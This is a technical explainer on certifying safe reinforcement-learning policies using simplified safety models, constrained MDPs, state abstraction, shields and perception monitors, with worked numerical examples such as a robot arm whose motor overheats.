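# Certifying reinforcement-learning policies with a separate, simplified safety model

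## What it means to certify a policy with a separate safety model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy that earns high reward may still cause harm, so anyone deploying it needs separate evidence that it is safe. One way to get this evidence is to build a second, much smaller model of the environment that includes only what is relevant to safety, and evaluate the policy on that model. The result is a certificate, which states a bound on harm and the assumptions under which the bound holds.

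### Environments, costs and abstractions

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state and the policy picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

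For example, a robot arm might carry parts to a target position. Its state includes the positions of the arm and the target, and how often the motor has run in the last hour. The arm earns reward when it delivers a part. The motor overheats if it runs too often without a rest, wherever the target is.

Overheating calls for a second signal, a cost, which counts unsafe behaviour separately from reward. An MDP with a cost and a cost limit is a constrained MDP (CMDP). In the version that Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, work with, an episode lasts H steps, and the task is to find the policy that maximises

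E[R₁ + … + R_H] subject to E[C₁ + … + C_H] ≤ c,

where R and C are the reward and cost at each step, c is the limit, and E averages over the chances in the environment and over the policy's own random choices. A policy whose expected cost exceeds c counts as unsafe.

Most of the arm's state has nothing to do with heat. Suppose the controller distinguishes 500 arm positions, 500 target positions and 60 levels of recent motor use. The concrete environment, in which the policy acts and earns its reward, then has 15 million states. The safety model, which only has to represent overheating, needs 60. An abstraction function maps each concrete state to one state of the safety model, keeping some features (here, recent motor use) and dropping the rest.

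The safety model can leave out the target because a given action heats the motor by the same amount whether the target is near or far. A policy will move the arm more when the target is far away, but the target affects the motor only through the actions the policy chooses. If heavier parts strained the motor more, the model would have to keep the part's weight.

Simão and colleagues call an abstraction cost-model-irrelevant if it merges two states only when every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each merged state. A policy defined on the merged states then has the same expected cost in the safety model as in the concrete environment.

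### A running example

Their paper contains a problem small enough to solve by hand. Each episode has two steps. The first step has zero cost and zero reward. Whichever action the policy takes, the next state is s10 with probability p = 0.9 or s11 with probability 0.1. The policy then chooses between actions a and b.

| State after the first step | Probability | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
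| s10 | 0.9 | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost 0 |
| s11 | 0.1 | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 0 |

The cost limit is 0.1. The two digits in a state's name represent two features. The second digit doesn't affect cost, because action a has a cost of 1 and action b has a cost of 0 in both s10 and s11. The safety model therefore drops the second digit and merges s10 and s11 into a single state, s1.

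In s11 the best choice is b, which earns the reward at no cost. In s10 only a earns a reward, and it has a cost of 1. The expected cost of an episode is therefore p times the probability of taking a in s10, so the limit allows that probability to be at most c/p = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The best safe policy takes a with probability 1/9 in s10 and always takes b in s11. Its expected cost is 0.1, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. Without the limit, the best policy would always take a in s10, for an expected reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.9.

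### Why safety stays apart from reward

Instead of tracking cost separately, one can subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost. In s10 of the running example, action a is then worth 1 − λ and b is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes a, and its expected cost is nine times the limit. If λ is above 1, the best policy never takes a, which is safe but earns 0.1, half of what is possible within the limit. If λ is 1, the two actions tie, so every mixture of them scores equally well, including the unsafe ones. No fixed λ therefore makes it uniquely optimal to take a with probability one ninth, the most the limit allows.

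This holds beyond the example. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but the best policy in a CMDP may have to, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Merging the cost into the reward therefore does not in general recover the right policy, even with the best possible multiplier. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs: not all of them can be expressed with a reward function that depends only on state and action, and not on time.

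Many training algorithms use a penalty but keep adjusting λ as the policy changes. This can work well in practice, but it does not by itself establish that the policy it finds is within the limit.

Keeping the safety model separate is also practical. An engineer who knows the motor can describe how it heats and cools without knowing next month's targets, and that description stays the same when the targets change and the reward changes with them. Simão and colleagues base their approach on this point, arguing that an expert can often describe the safety-relevant dynamics easily. They also argue that nobody should deploy a learning system in a dangerous setting without such a description, because the alternative is random exploration.

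### Three claims about safety

"The policy is safe" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to express safety mathematically. Three kinds of claim matter most for certification.

The strictest requirement is that the policy never reaches a bad state. In the running example, if any step that incurs a cost counts as bad, only a policy that never takes action a meets this requirement, and the expected reward falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Wachi and colleagues note that, in general, requirements that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward. In many environments no policy can meet them, because every action carries a small chance of failure.

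A weaker claim is that the policy reaches a bad state with at most some stated probability, such as one episode in a thousand. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) seek a policy that maximises reward while keeping the probability of ever breaking a safety rule under a threshold. The rule applies to whole sequences of states, so it can require, for example, that the motor never runs for ten steps in a row.

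A third kind of claim, used with CMDPs, is that the expected cost stays within a limit. This claim is popular partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

If every visit to a bad state costs 1, the expected-cost claim implies the probability claim. The probability of at least one bad visit is at most the expected number of bad visits, because each episode with a bad visit adds at least 1 to the count. Wachi and colleagues prove this. A limit of 0.1 on expected cost therefore guarantees that an episode contains a bad state with probability at most 0.1. In the running example, the probability and the expected cost are equal because an episode can incur a cost only once.

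A limit on the expected number of failures also limits the probability of failure, but only if every failure counts in full. Many algorithms discount later steps, so the limit on probability no longer follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds only about 0.0066 to the total, so a policy that is certain to fail at step 500, and only there, would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

What it means to meet the limit also depends on the cost assigned to each event. Suppose the robot arm's engineers set a cost of 1 for a forced cool-down and 5 for a motor fire, with a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost per shift. A policy that forces a cool-down in one shift out of ten and never starts a fire has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A policy that never forces a cool-down but starts a fire in one shift out of fifty has an expected cost of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Both meet the limit exactly, but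 over a thousand shifts the first causes about a hundred cool-downs and the second about twenty fires.

More generally, if a severe failure has cost K, a limit of c on expected cost guarantees only that the failure's probability is at most c/K. With a limit of 0.1, the engineers would have to assign a fire a cost of 1,000 to keep fires below one shift in 10,000. Whoever picks K therefore also decides how many fires the certificate allows, quite possibly without noticing.

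Even when a cost measures harm fairly, it can be concentrated in a few episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect in trained policies. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a standard algorithm designed to keep expected cost within a limit. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task with hazards, its policies had a mean cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These figures come from only three training runs. Of the nine reported pairings of algorithm and task, only CPO on PointGoal1 kept even the mean cost within the limit, and it earned little reward.

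One remedy is to apply a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, as *SteinGate* (2026) does. A soft threshold makes the average approximate the probability of exceeding the limit, while an exponential makes very costly episodes count far more than moderate ones. Either function makes the resulting claim more informative about rare disasters than a plain expectation, but someone still has to choose which to use.

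### Testing a policy instead of computing one

Researchers had long used abstractions in reinforcement learning before 2021, mostly to save work. They merged similar states, solved the smaller MDP, and ran the solution in the original one. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) notes that the smaller problem is easier to solve and that its solution can work well in the original. This use raises the question of how well a policy learned in the abstraction performs in the original MDP, which *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) examines.

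Simão and colleagues reverse the procedure. They compute the policy in the concrete environment, where it can use every feature, and use the abstraction to test whether that policy is safe.

A model used only to test a policy can contain less than one used to produce it, which has to include everything that matters for reward. For the robot arm, the model that produces the policy has to include the target, because a policy that cannot see the target is useless even if it keeps the motor cool. The model that tests the policy can leave the target out.

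In the running example, a policy computed in the safety model observes only s1, so it must take a with the same probability in s10 and s11. The limit caps that probability at 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The best policy in the concrete environment earns 0.2, a small difference because the example is small. It has the same expected cost but earns more because it takes a only where a increases the reward.

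We test the concrete policy by adding up how often it takes each action across all the concrete states that share an abstract state. It takes a in s10 with overall probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and never takes it in s11. In the safety model, this means taking a in s1 with probability 0.1. Each such action has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.1 and the policy barely passes.

The addition uses the figure 0.9, however, which is not in the safety model. The safety model records only that every episode goes from its starting state to s1. How the episodes divide between s10 and s11 depends on the concrete environment, and a learner may not know it at first. Much of the *AlwaysSafe* algorithm, which shares its name with the paper, deals with this uncertainty by holding back a concrete policy until it passes the test under every transition probability still consistent with the data.

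Simão and colleagues present the reversal as new, which seems fair for CMDPs. Related research on shields, mechanisms that restrict or replace a policy's actions to enforce a safety requirement, used a similar simplification. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that researchers who build shields commonly model only the transitions relevant to safety.

### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate of this kind has to specify the claimed property, the safety model, the link between that model and the concrete environment, and the policies covered.

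The property is one of the claims described above, with its numbers, time span and starting point filled in. In the running example, the property is that expected cost over two steps from the start is at most 0.1. This limits the average cost of an episode as calculated at the start, and the expected cost from a later state can be higher. Once the best safe policy reaches s10, its expected cost for the rest of the episode is one ninth, which is over the limit, but the zero cost in s11 offsets the excess in the average. An operator who needs the bound to hold from every state along the way needs a different certificate. It also matters whether the property holds during training or only for the finished policy, a distinction that Wachi and colleagues use to sort the algorithms in their survey.

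The safety model consists of the merged states, their transition probabilities and their costs. It may come from an expert or from data. In the running example, it says little more than that a has cost 1 in s1 and b has cost 0.

The link is the argument that connects a bound computed in the safety model to the concrete environment. The strongest link is an equality, as with a cost-model-irrelevant abstraction. When the match is only approximate, the guarantee must be weakened to account for the mismatch. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) divides a continuous system into a grid, shows that a policy stays safe on the grid with at least the required probability, and then bounds how far that probability can differ on the original system. If the bound on the difference were 0.03, a guaranteed probability of 0.95 on the grid would become 0.92 on the original system. A link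 can also be statistical. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate a set of possible transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and their guarantee holds with the same confidence.

The other parts are worth little without a sound link. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show how merging states carelessly breaks that link. In their example, the abstraction merges two states that lead to different places under the same action. Where the action leads from the merged state then depends on what the policy did one step earlier, so no single transition probability is correct. One can still compute with an average, but the result is not guaranteed to bound anything in the concrete environment.

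The last part is the set of policies covered, which can be wide or narrow. A shield covers every policy that acts through it, including one that is still learning. Other certificates cover a single finished policy and stop applying if it is retrained. The running example has both a broad certificate and a narrow one. Any policy that ignores the second digit and takes a with probability at most 0.1 is within the limit for any p, because its expected cost does not depend on how episodes divide between s10 and s11. The policy that takes a with probability 1/9 in s10 and never in s11 earns more, but it is within the limit only if p is at most 0.9. At p = 0.95 its expected cost is about 0.106, so the certificate is false.

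## Choosing what the safety model keeps

Each feature that the abstraction function drops makes the safety model smaller, but dropping a feature that affects cost can also make the certificate false. An engineer therefore needs an exact criterion for which states may be merged, and a way to apply it when the environment has too many states to list.

### A test for merging states

Write φ for the abstraction function, and call the concrete states that φ maps to the same safety-model state a group. Simão and colleagues define φ as cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy two conditions, for every action a and every group G:

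C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), where both sums run over the states s′ in G.

The second condition compares sums because only the group that the environment moves to matters, and not which member of it.

The definition adapts an older one called bisimulation, which has the same two conditions with reward in place of cost. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces bisimulation to work by Kemeny and Snell in 1960 on when merging the states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain. Using cost instead of reward allows more merging when reward depends on more features than cost does. In the running example, a bisimulation could not merge s10 and s11, because action a earns a reward of 1 in s10 and 0 in s11.

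Anyone with a transition table can run the test. Take a cut-down robot arm whose motor is cool or hot and whose target is near or far. These are the rows for the action "run" from the two cool states:

| From | cool, near | cool, far | hot, near | hot, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool, near | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| cool, far | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model can drop the target only if "run" has the same cost in both cool states and their rows have the same totals when the columns are added up by group. Both rows total 0.40 for cool and 0.60 for hot, so the totals match, although no single column does. The same conditions must hold for every other action and for the two hot states. In a large group, it is enough to compare each state with one chosen member.

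Whether a group passes the test depends on how all the states are grouped. If the engineer separates "hot, near" from "hot, far", the two cool states reach "hot, near" with probabilities 0.20 and 0.50, so they fail the test and have to be separated too. The engineer therefore has to test all the groups again after any split.

If the sums are close but unequal, the safety model can still give a bound that allows for the mismatch. Some methods for transfer between tasks need only a weaker condition.

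### Building the model from features

The full robot arm has 15 million states, too many to compare row by row, so Simão and colleagues use a factored MDP instead of a table. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of features. For each action, a feature's next value depends only on certain current features, called its parents. Given the current state and action, the features' next values are independent of each other, so the probability of the next state is the product of the probabilities of each feature's next value.

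The construction then takes three steps:

1. Start with the features that appear in the cost function.
2. Add every parent of every feature on the list, under any action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The procedure must stop, because there are finitely many features and every round except the last adds at least one. The final list contains the ancestors of the cost, and the abstraction function keeps exactly these features.

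Consider an arm with five features and a cost of 1 for every step in which the motor is overheated.

| Feature | Values | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | normal, overheated | motor, fan |
| Fan | running, stopped | fan, filter |
| Filter | clean, clogged | filter |
| Arm position | 500 positions | arm position |
| Target position | 500 positions | target position |

The list of features starts with the motor. The first round adds the fan, because a stopped fan lets the motor overheat. The second round adds the filter, because a clogged filter can stop the fan. The third round adds nothing, so the safety model keeps these three features. It has 8 states, while the concrete environment has 2 million.

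Simão and colleagues prove that this construction always passes the test. If states s₁ and s₂ agree on all the retained features, their costs are equal, because the cost function uses only those features. For transitions, the probability of a next state is the product of a factor for its retained features and a factor for its dropped ones. All the next states in a group have the same retained values, so the retained factor is constant when we sum over the group. The dropped features take every possible combination of values, so their factor sums to 1. The sum therefore equals the probability of the retained values, which depends only on their parents. The parents are all retained features, so the sum is the same for s₁ and s₂.

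How much smaller the safety model is than the original depends on the problem. In one test problem with three states, moving from any state has a cost of 1 and staying has a cost of 0. The cost doesn't depend on any state features, so the safety model has a single state. In another, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and incurs a cost for coming within two squares of the edge. This cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstraction drops nothing and the safety model is as large as the original.

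The construction can also keep more information than necessary. Suppose the motor's heating depends on the total weight of two parts, each weighing a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 10, and the weights stay fixed during a shift. The construction keeps both weights, which makes 100 combinations, although a model with only the 19 possible totals would pass the test. The extra combinations waste computation but do not affect safety.

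### What happens when a needed feature is missing

The filter is the easiest feature to overlook because it does not directly affect the motor or appear in the cost function. Suppose the engineers leave it out.

Suppose an episode has three steps and starts with a normal motor and a running fan. Before the second step, the fan stops with probability 0.02 if the filter is clean and 0.5 if it is clogged. If the arm runs for a step while the fan is stopped, the motor overheats in the next step. A policy that runs the arm in every step can therefore incur a cost only in the third step. Its expected cost is 0.02 with a clean filter and 0.5 with a clogged one.

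A model without the filter can include only one probability that the fan stops. If the engineers measure it on a fleet in which one machine in twenty has a clogged filter, they get 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044. The safety model then gives the policy an expected cost of 0.044, within a limit of 0.1. On a machine with a clogged filter, the true expected cost is 0.5, five times the limit. The certificate is correct for the average over the fleet they measured, but as the filters age and more than one machine in six has a clogged filter, the fleet average exceeds the limit too.

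Only data from the machines can reveal this error, because the safety model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If someone has recorded the state of the filters, splitting the records by filter state gives 0.02 and 0.5, but the test requires equal numbers. If nobody has, each machine's history may still reveal the error. In a correct safety model, the current state contains everything in the past that matters for future costs. If fans that stopped yesterday are more likely to stop today, even from the same current state, the model lacks a feature.

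The list of parents can also mislead when each entry looks right. Suppose the motor has two cooling pumps and overheats only if both fail. Each pump fails with probability 0.1 in any weather. In calm weather the pumps fail independently, so both fail with probability 0.01. In a storm they fail only together, when a power cut stops both, so both fail with probability 0.1. An engineer who checks the pumps one at a time finds that weather affects neither and drops it. The model then treats the pumps' next values as independent and understates the risk in a storm by a factor of ten. Combining the pumps into a single feature with four values fixes the error, because weather is then clearly one of that feature's parents.

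### Why the expected cost carries over

If the abstraction passes the test, a policy that sees only the retained features has exactly the same expected cost in the safety model as in the concrete environment. Simão and colleagues derive this from a known result about abstractions that preserve reward, using a proof that works backwards from the end of the episode.

Let V(s, t) be the expected cost from step t to the last step H, starting in the concrete state s, and let V̄(s̄, t) be the same quantity in the safety model. The policy takes action a with probability π(a | φ(s), t), which is the same for all states in a group.

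At the last step, V(s, H) is the sum over actions of π(a | φ(s), H) × C(s, a). Each factor has the same value for every state in a group, so V(s, H) = V̄(φ(s), H).

Now suppose that V and V̄ agree at step t + 1. Then all the next states in a group G have the same expected future cost, V̄(G, t + 1), and

V(s, t) = Σₐ π(a | φ(s), t) × [ C(s, a) + Σ_G P(G | s, a) × V̄(G, t + 1) ],

where P(G | s, a) is the total probability of moving into G. The test guarantees that C(s, a) and P(G | s, a) have the same values as in the safety model. The right-hand side is therefore V̄(φ(s), t), and V and V̄ also agree at step t. Repeating the argument takes the equality back to step 1, and averaging over the starting states gives the result for the whole episode.

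The equality holds from every state and at every step, so an operator can use the same model to get a bound from the middle of an episode. In general, an abstract model averages the transition probabilities of the states it merges, and someone has to choose the weights. When the test succeeds, these probabilities are equal, so any weights give the same model, however common each concrete state is within its group. Without the filter, the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.5, so the result depended on the mix of machines.

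### Policies that use dropped features

The proof requires the policy to act the same way in every state of a group. The best policy in the running example does not, since it takes action a with probability 1/9 in s10 and never in s11. Its expected cost is p/9, where p is the probability of reaching s10.

The expected cost is 0.100 when p = 0.9, which is within the limit of 0.1, but it is 0.111 when p = 1. The safety model is the same in both cases because it does not contain p. No calculation that uses only this model and the policy can certify the limit, because the same calculation would also certify it when p = 1, where the expected cost exceeds it.

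This can easily happen in practice, because a learner has to estimate p. Simão and colleagues consider an optimistic learner, which assumes the most favourable value its data allow. If the data place p between 0.85 and 0.95, the learner assumes 0.85 and takes a in s10 with probability 0.1/0.85, or about 0.118. If p is really 0.9, the expected cost is about 0.106, so the policy is unsafe even though the safety model is exactly right.

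The safety model's costs still give the correct expected cost for any policy, even one that uses dropped features, once the overall probability of each action in each group is known for every step. Here, the overall probability of a in s1 is determined by p, which the safety model cannot provide.

One way to complete the argument is to get p from a known or estimated model of the concrete environment. Another is to assume the worst-case value of p. The overall probability of a in s1 is a weighted average of the policy's probabilities in s10 and s11, which are 1/9 and 0, so it is at most 1/9 for every p. The expected cost is therefore at most about 0.111, which would certify a limit of 0.12 but not 0.1.

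In longer episodes, the calculation runs backwards from the last step. In each group, it uses the action probabilities of the concrete state that leads to the highest expected future cost. The result is a valid bound in every environment that shares the safety model, but it can be very loose. For example, a policy that always takes action a in s11 and never in s10 has an expected cost of 0.1 at p = 0.9, but its worst-case bound is 1. The calculation also requires the policy's action probabilities in every state of a group, which are hard to obtain for a neural network that takes images as input.

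### Reading the retained features from images

So far the retained features have been available as numbers, but a robot with a camera gets pixels, which must be converted into a state of the safety model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) does this with an object detector. The detector extracts only the positions of the objects that matter for safety, while the policy receives the whole image and can use all of it to earn reward.

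Before training starts, the engineers write equations for how the robot and the hazards move, and a rule for which control choices are allowed. A theorem prover then checks that a system that starts safely and always follows the rule stays safe forever. The engineers use this proof to derive a monitor, a function that labels each action safe or unsafe given the objects' positions. During training, the detector reads these positions from each image, and the monitor checks the action that the policy proposes. If the action is unsafe, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe action.

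Their simplest example is a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle. With speed v, maximum braking B and T seconds between decisions, the monitor allows an acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where d is the distance to the obstacle and ε is a margin for perception error. Take a speed of 2 metres per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds. Coasting (a = 0) is then allowed only if d − ε is more than 1.2 metres, which is 0.2 metres of travel before the next decision plus 1 metre to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the detector must report more than 1.5.

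Hunt and colleagues prove that every state reached is safe if the detector places each object within ε of its true position, the equations cover everything the environment can do, and a safe action is always available. They also prove that if a learning algorithm would converge to the best policy without the monitor, it converges to the best safe policy with the monitor in place. The policy can use features that the safety model drops here because the monitor checks every action against the features the model keeps, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often each concrete state occurs.

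They compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
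| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, a policy can earn more reward by hitting obstacles, because collisions create more mess to clean up. The monitor prevented this without reducing reward.

These are strong results for visually simple simulations, in which each kind of object always has the same size. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on images they made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. It is hard to call their assumptions mild, as they do, for an outdoor camera, because nobody can check that a neural network is accurate to within ε on every image it will receive.

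If the error is larger than ε, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the detector in the braking example reports an obstacle at 1.55 metres when the true distance is 1.05 metres. The monitor allows coasting, but the vehicle needs 1.2 metres, so it hits the obstacle. Missing an object is worse, because no margin covers an obstacle with no reported position. The theorem shows only that the detected positions satisfy the safety property. The true positions are safe too if the property includes a large enough margin, as it does in the braking example.

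### Detectors that are sometimes wrong

More recent research replaces the fixed error bound with a probability. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the detector output a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They use conformal prediction to calibrate the sets on labelled images, so that a new set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 0.95. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

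One test of the idea used a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The safety model has 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. The shield generally made failure less likely than one that relied on a single estimate. But raising the coverage from 0.95 towards 0.995 made the sets of possible states larger, so the aircraft more often had no action that was safe in all of them.

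The coverage is an average over the calibration images. If 5% of those images show the aircraft near the edge of the taxiway, the detector could be wrong about all of them and still have 95% coverage. A policy that spends half its time near the edge would then get a wrong set about half the time. The shield also changes which states the aircraft visits, so the coverage measured beforehand may not hold once the shield is in use. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a safety guarantee under imperfect perception to future work.

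Scarbro and Mangal (2026) provide such a guarantee in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* by estimating the detector's error rates separately for each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the policy visits each state. Scarbro and Mangal use a finite number of labelled images to calculate an interval for each rate, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true rates with a stated confidence. Their shield then tracks the range of possible probabilities for each state, given the detector's outputs so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β throughout that range.

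One of their examples has two states, and an action that is safe only in state 1. Before the latest report, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then gives an output that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The least favourable combination puts the probability of state 1 at

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

The shield therefore blocks the action if β is 0.6, even though the most favourable combination gives 0.87.

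If an allowed action that really is safe keeps the system in the safe region with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound falls quickly as H grows. In the taxiing task, γ is 1 and a run lasts 20 steps, so β = 0.95 guarantees a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of staying safe for the whole run. Raising that guarantee to 0.95 would need β of about 0.997. The bound assumes that the model of how the aircraft moves is exact and that the error rates in use stay within the intervals. Fog could push the error rates outside those intervals if the labelled images included none.

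Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulations for each setting. With each method at its lowest failure rate, their shield failed in 25.5% of taxiing runs and was stuck in 21.5%, while a version that used point estimates of the error rates failed in 35.5% and was stuck in 15.5%. The full method was too slow for their two larger problems, which have only 82 and 344 states.

In a separate comparison using the 2025 study's detector, 12.5% of taxiing runs with the conformal shield failed, 85.5% got stuck, and 2% finished safely. With the newer shield, 32% failed, 46% got stuck, and 22% finished safely. Safe completion was this rare at these settings even though the safety model had just 16 states and its transition probabilities were known exactly.

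## Learning for reward under a cost limit when the safety model is known

A learner that trains in the real environment has to stay within the cost limit from the first episode, whereas in a simulator, unsafe behaviour harms nobody and only the finished policy has to stay within the limit. Simão and colleagues designed AlwaysSafe for training in the real environment. The learner is given the exact safety model, including its costs and transition probabilities, but must learn the rewards and transition probabilities of the concrete environment. Before each episode, it computes a policy whose expected cost must be within the limit, then runs the policy and adds the results to its data.

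### Planning with occupancies

A planner that knows the whole environment can solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that this method can fail under a cost limit. The limit applies to the whole episode, so how often a policy may take a in s10 depends on the cost it incurs everywhere else.

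A linear program solves the problem by choosing for all states at once. Its variables are occupancies. The occupancy y_t(s, a) is the probability that, at step t, the environment is in state s and the policy takes action a. The program is

maximise Σ y_t(s, a) R(s, a) subject to Σ y_t(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ c,

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions. Further constraints restrict the occupancies to those that some policy can produce. At step 1 they must match the starting probabilities. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

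Σₐ y_t(s, a) = Σ y_{t−1}(s°, a°) P(s | s°, a°),

where the right-hand sum covers every previous state s° and action a°. To recover the policy, the planner divides each y_t(s, a) by the total for state s at that step.

In the running example, the best safe policy's occupancies at the second step are 0.1 for a in s10, 0.8 for b in s10, 0 for a in s11 and 0.1 for b in s11. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the expected cost is 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 0.1 + 0.8 gives the same probability of 1/9 for a in s10 as before.

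### The optimistic baseline

A learner that doesn't know P has to estimate it. Simão and colleagues start from OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, and also use it as their baseline. OptCMDP records how often each action in each state led to each next state, and puts a margin around every observed frequency. All the transition probabilities within these margins form a confidence set Ξ. In theory, the margins are wide enough that Ξ contains the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen in advance. The margins shrink as data accumulate.

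OptCMDP then picks the policy and member of Ξ that together give the highest expected reward. This optimism encourages exploration because the learner assumes the best about actions it has rarely tried.

Choosing the transition probabilities as well as the occupancies would multiply two unknowns, and the program would no longer be linear. OptCMDP avoids this with a further variable x_t(s, a, s′), the probability of being in s at step t, taking a and moving to s′. If P̂ is the observed frequency of that move and e is its margin, the constraint is

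(P̂ − e) y_t(s, a) ≤ x_t(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + e) y_t(s, a),

which is linear in x and y.

Suppose the data in the running example place p between 0.8 and 1. The optimistic choice is p = 0.8, because the environment then reaches s11 more often, and the reward there incurs no cost. The policy then takes a in s10 with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so its true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125. It earns 0.2125, more than the best safe policy, because it breaks the limit. OptCMDP also has to estimate the costs, and it uses the lowest ones consistent with its data, so its early policies can break the limit by more.

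Efroni and colleagues prove that the total excess over the limit grows no faster than about √K over K episodes. The running example shows why. Each episode's excess is roughly proportional to the margin around p (0.0125 with a margin of 0.1 and about 0.0011 with a margin of 0.01). The margin shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations, so the total excess is proportional to √K. A hundred times as many episodes means about ten times the total excess, so the average per episode falls towards zero.

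The bound for OptCMDP adds up the excess cost from only the episodes above the limit. For algorithms that adjust a penalty λ and need less computation, the proven bound covers only a sum in which episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. By that measure, a learner that alternates between expected costs of 0 and 0.2 has no violation under a limit of 0.1.

### Adding the safety model to the program

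AlwaysSafe adds a second set of occupancies, z, for the safety model. The occupancy of a safety-model state s̄ is the sum over the concrete states in its group:

z_t(s̄, a) = Σ y_t(s, a), summed over the states s that φ maps to s̄.

The cost limit now applies to z and uses the known costs C̄ of the safety model:

Σ z_t(s̄, a) C̄(s̄, a) ≤ c.

A final constraint requires z to follow the safety model's known transition probabilities. It would be redundant if the learner knew the concrete environment, but here it excludes members of Ξ that contradict the safety model. The learner can still be optimistic about rewards and concrete transitions, but not about anything the safety model specifies.

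In the running example, the safety model doesn't contain p, so the program can still set p = 0.8. In its solution, the occupancy is 0.1 for taking a in s10 and 0.2 for taking b in s11, which gives an assumed reward of 0.3. No safe policy can earn that much in the true environment.

### From the solution to a policy

The same solution gives two policies. Dividing the z values gives the abstract policy, which uses only the retained features. In the running example, it earns a reward of 0.18 and has an expected cost of 0.1 for every value of p. Dividing the y values gives the concrete policy, which can use every feature. In the example, this is the unsafe policy from the optimistic calculation, and its true cost is 0.1125.

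An agent that always followed the abstract policy would be safe but often useless, like a robot arm that can't see its target. Simão and colleagues therefore propose two ways to move to the concrete policy without exceeding the cost limit.

The switching variant applies a worst-case test to the concrete policy. With that policy held fixed, it solves another linear program to find the member of Ξ that maximizes the policy's expected cost. If this cost is within the limit, the learner runs the concrete policy; otherwise, it runs the abstract one. As published, the second program omits the safety model's transition probabilities, so the learner can reject a policy because of dynamics that the safety model excludes. This makes the test stricter than necessary but no less safe.

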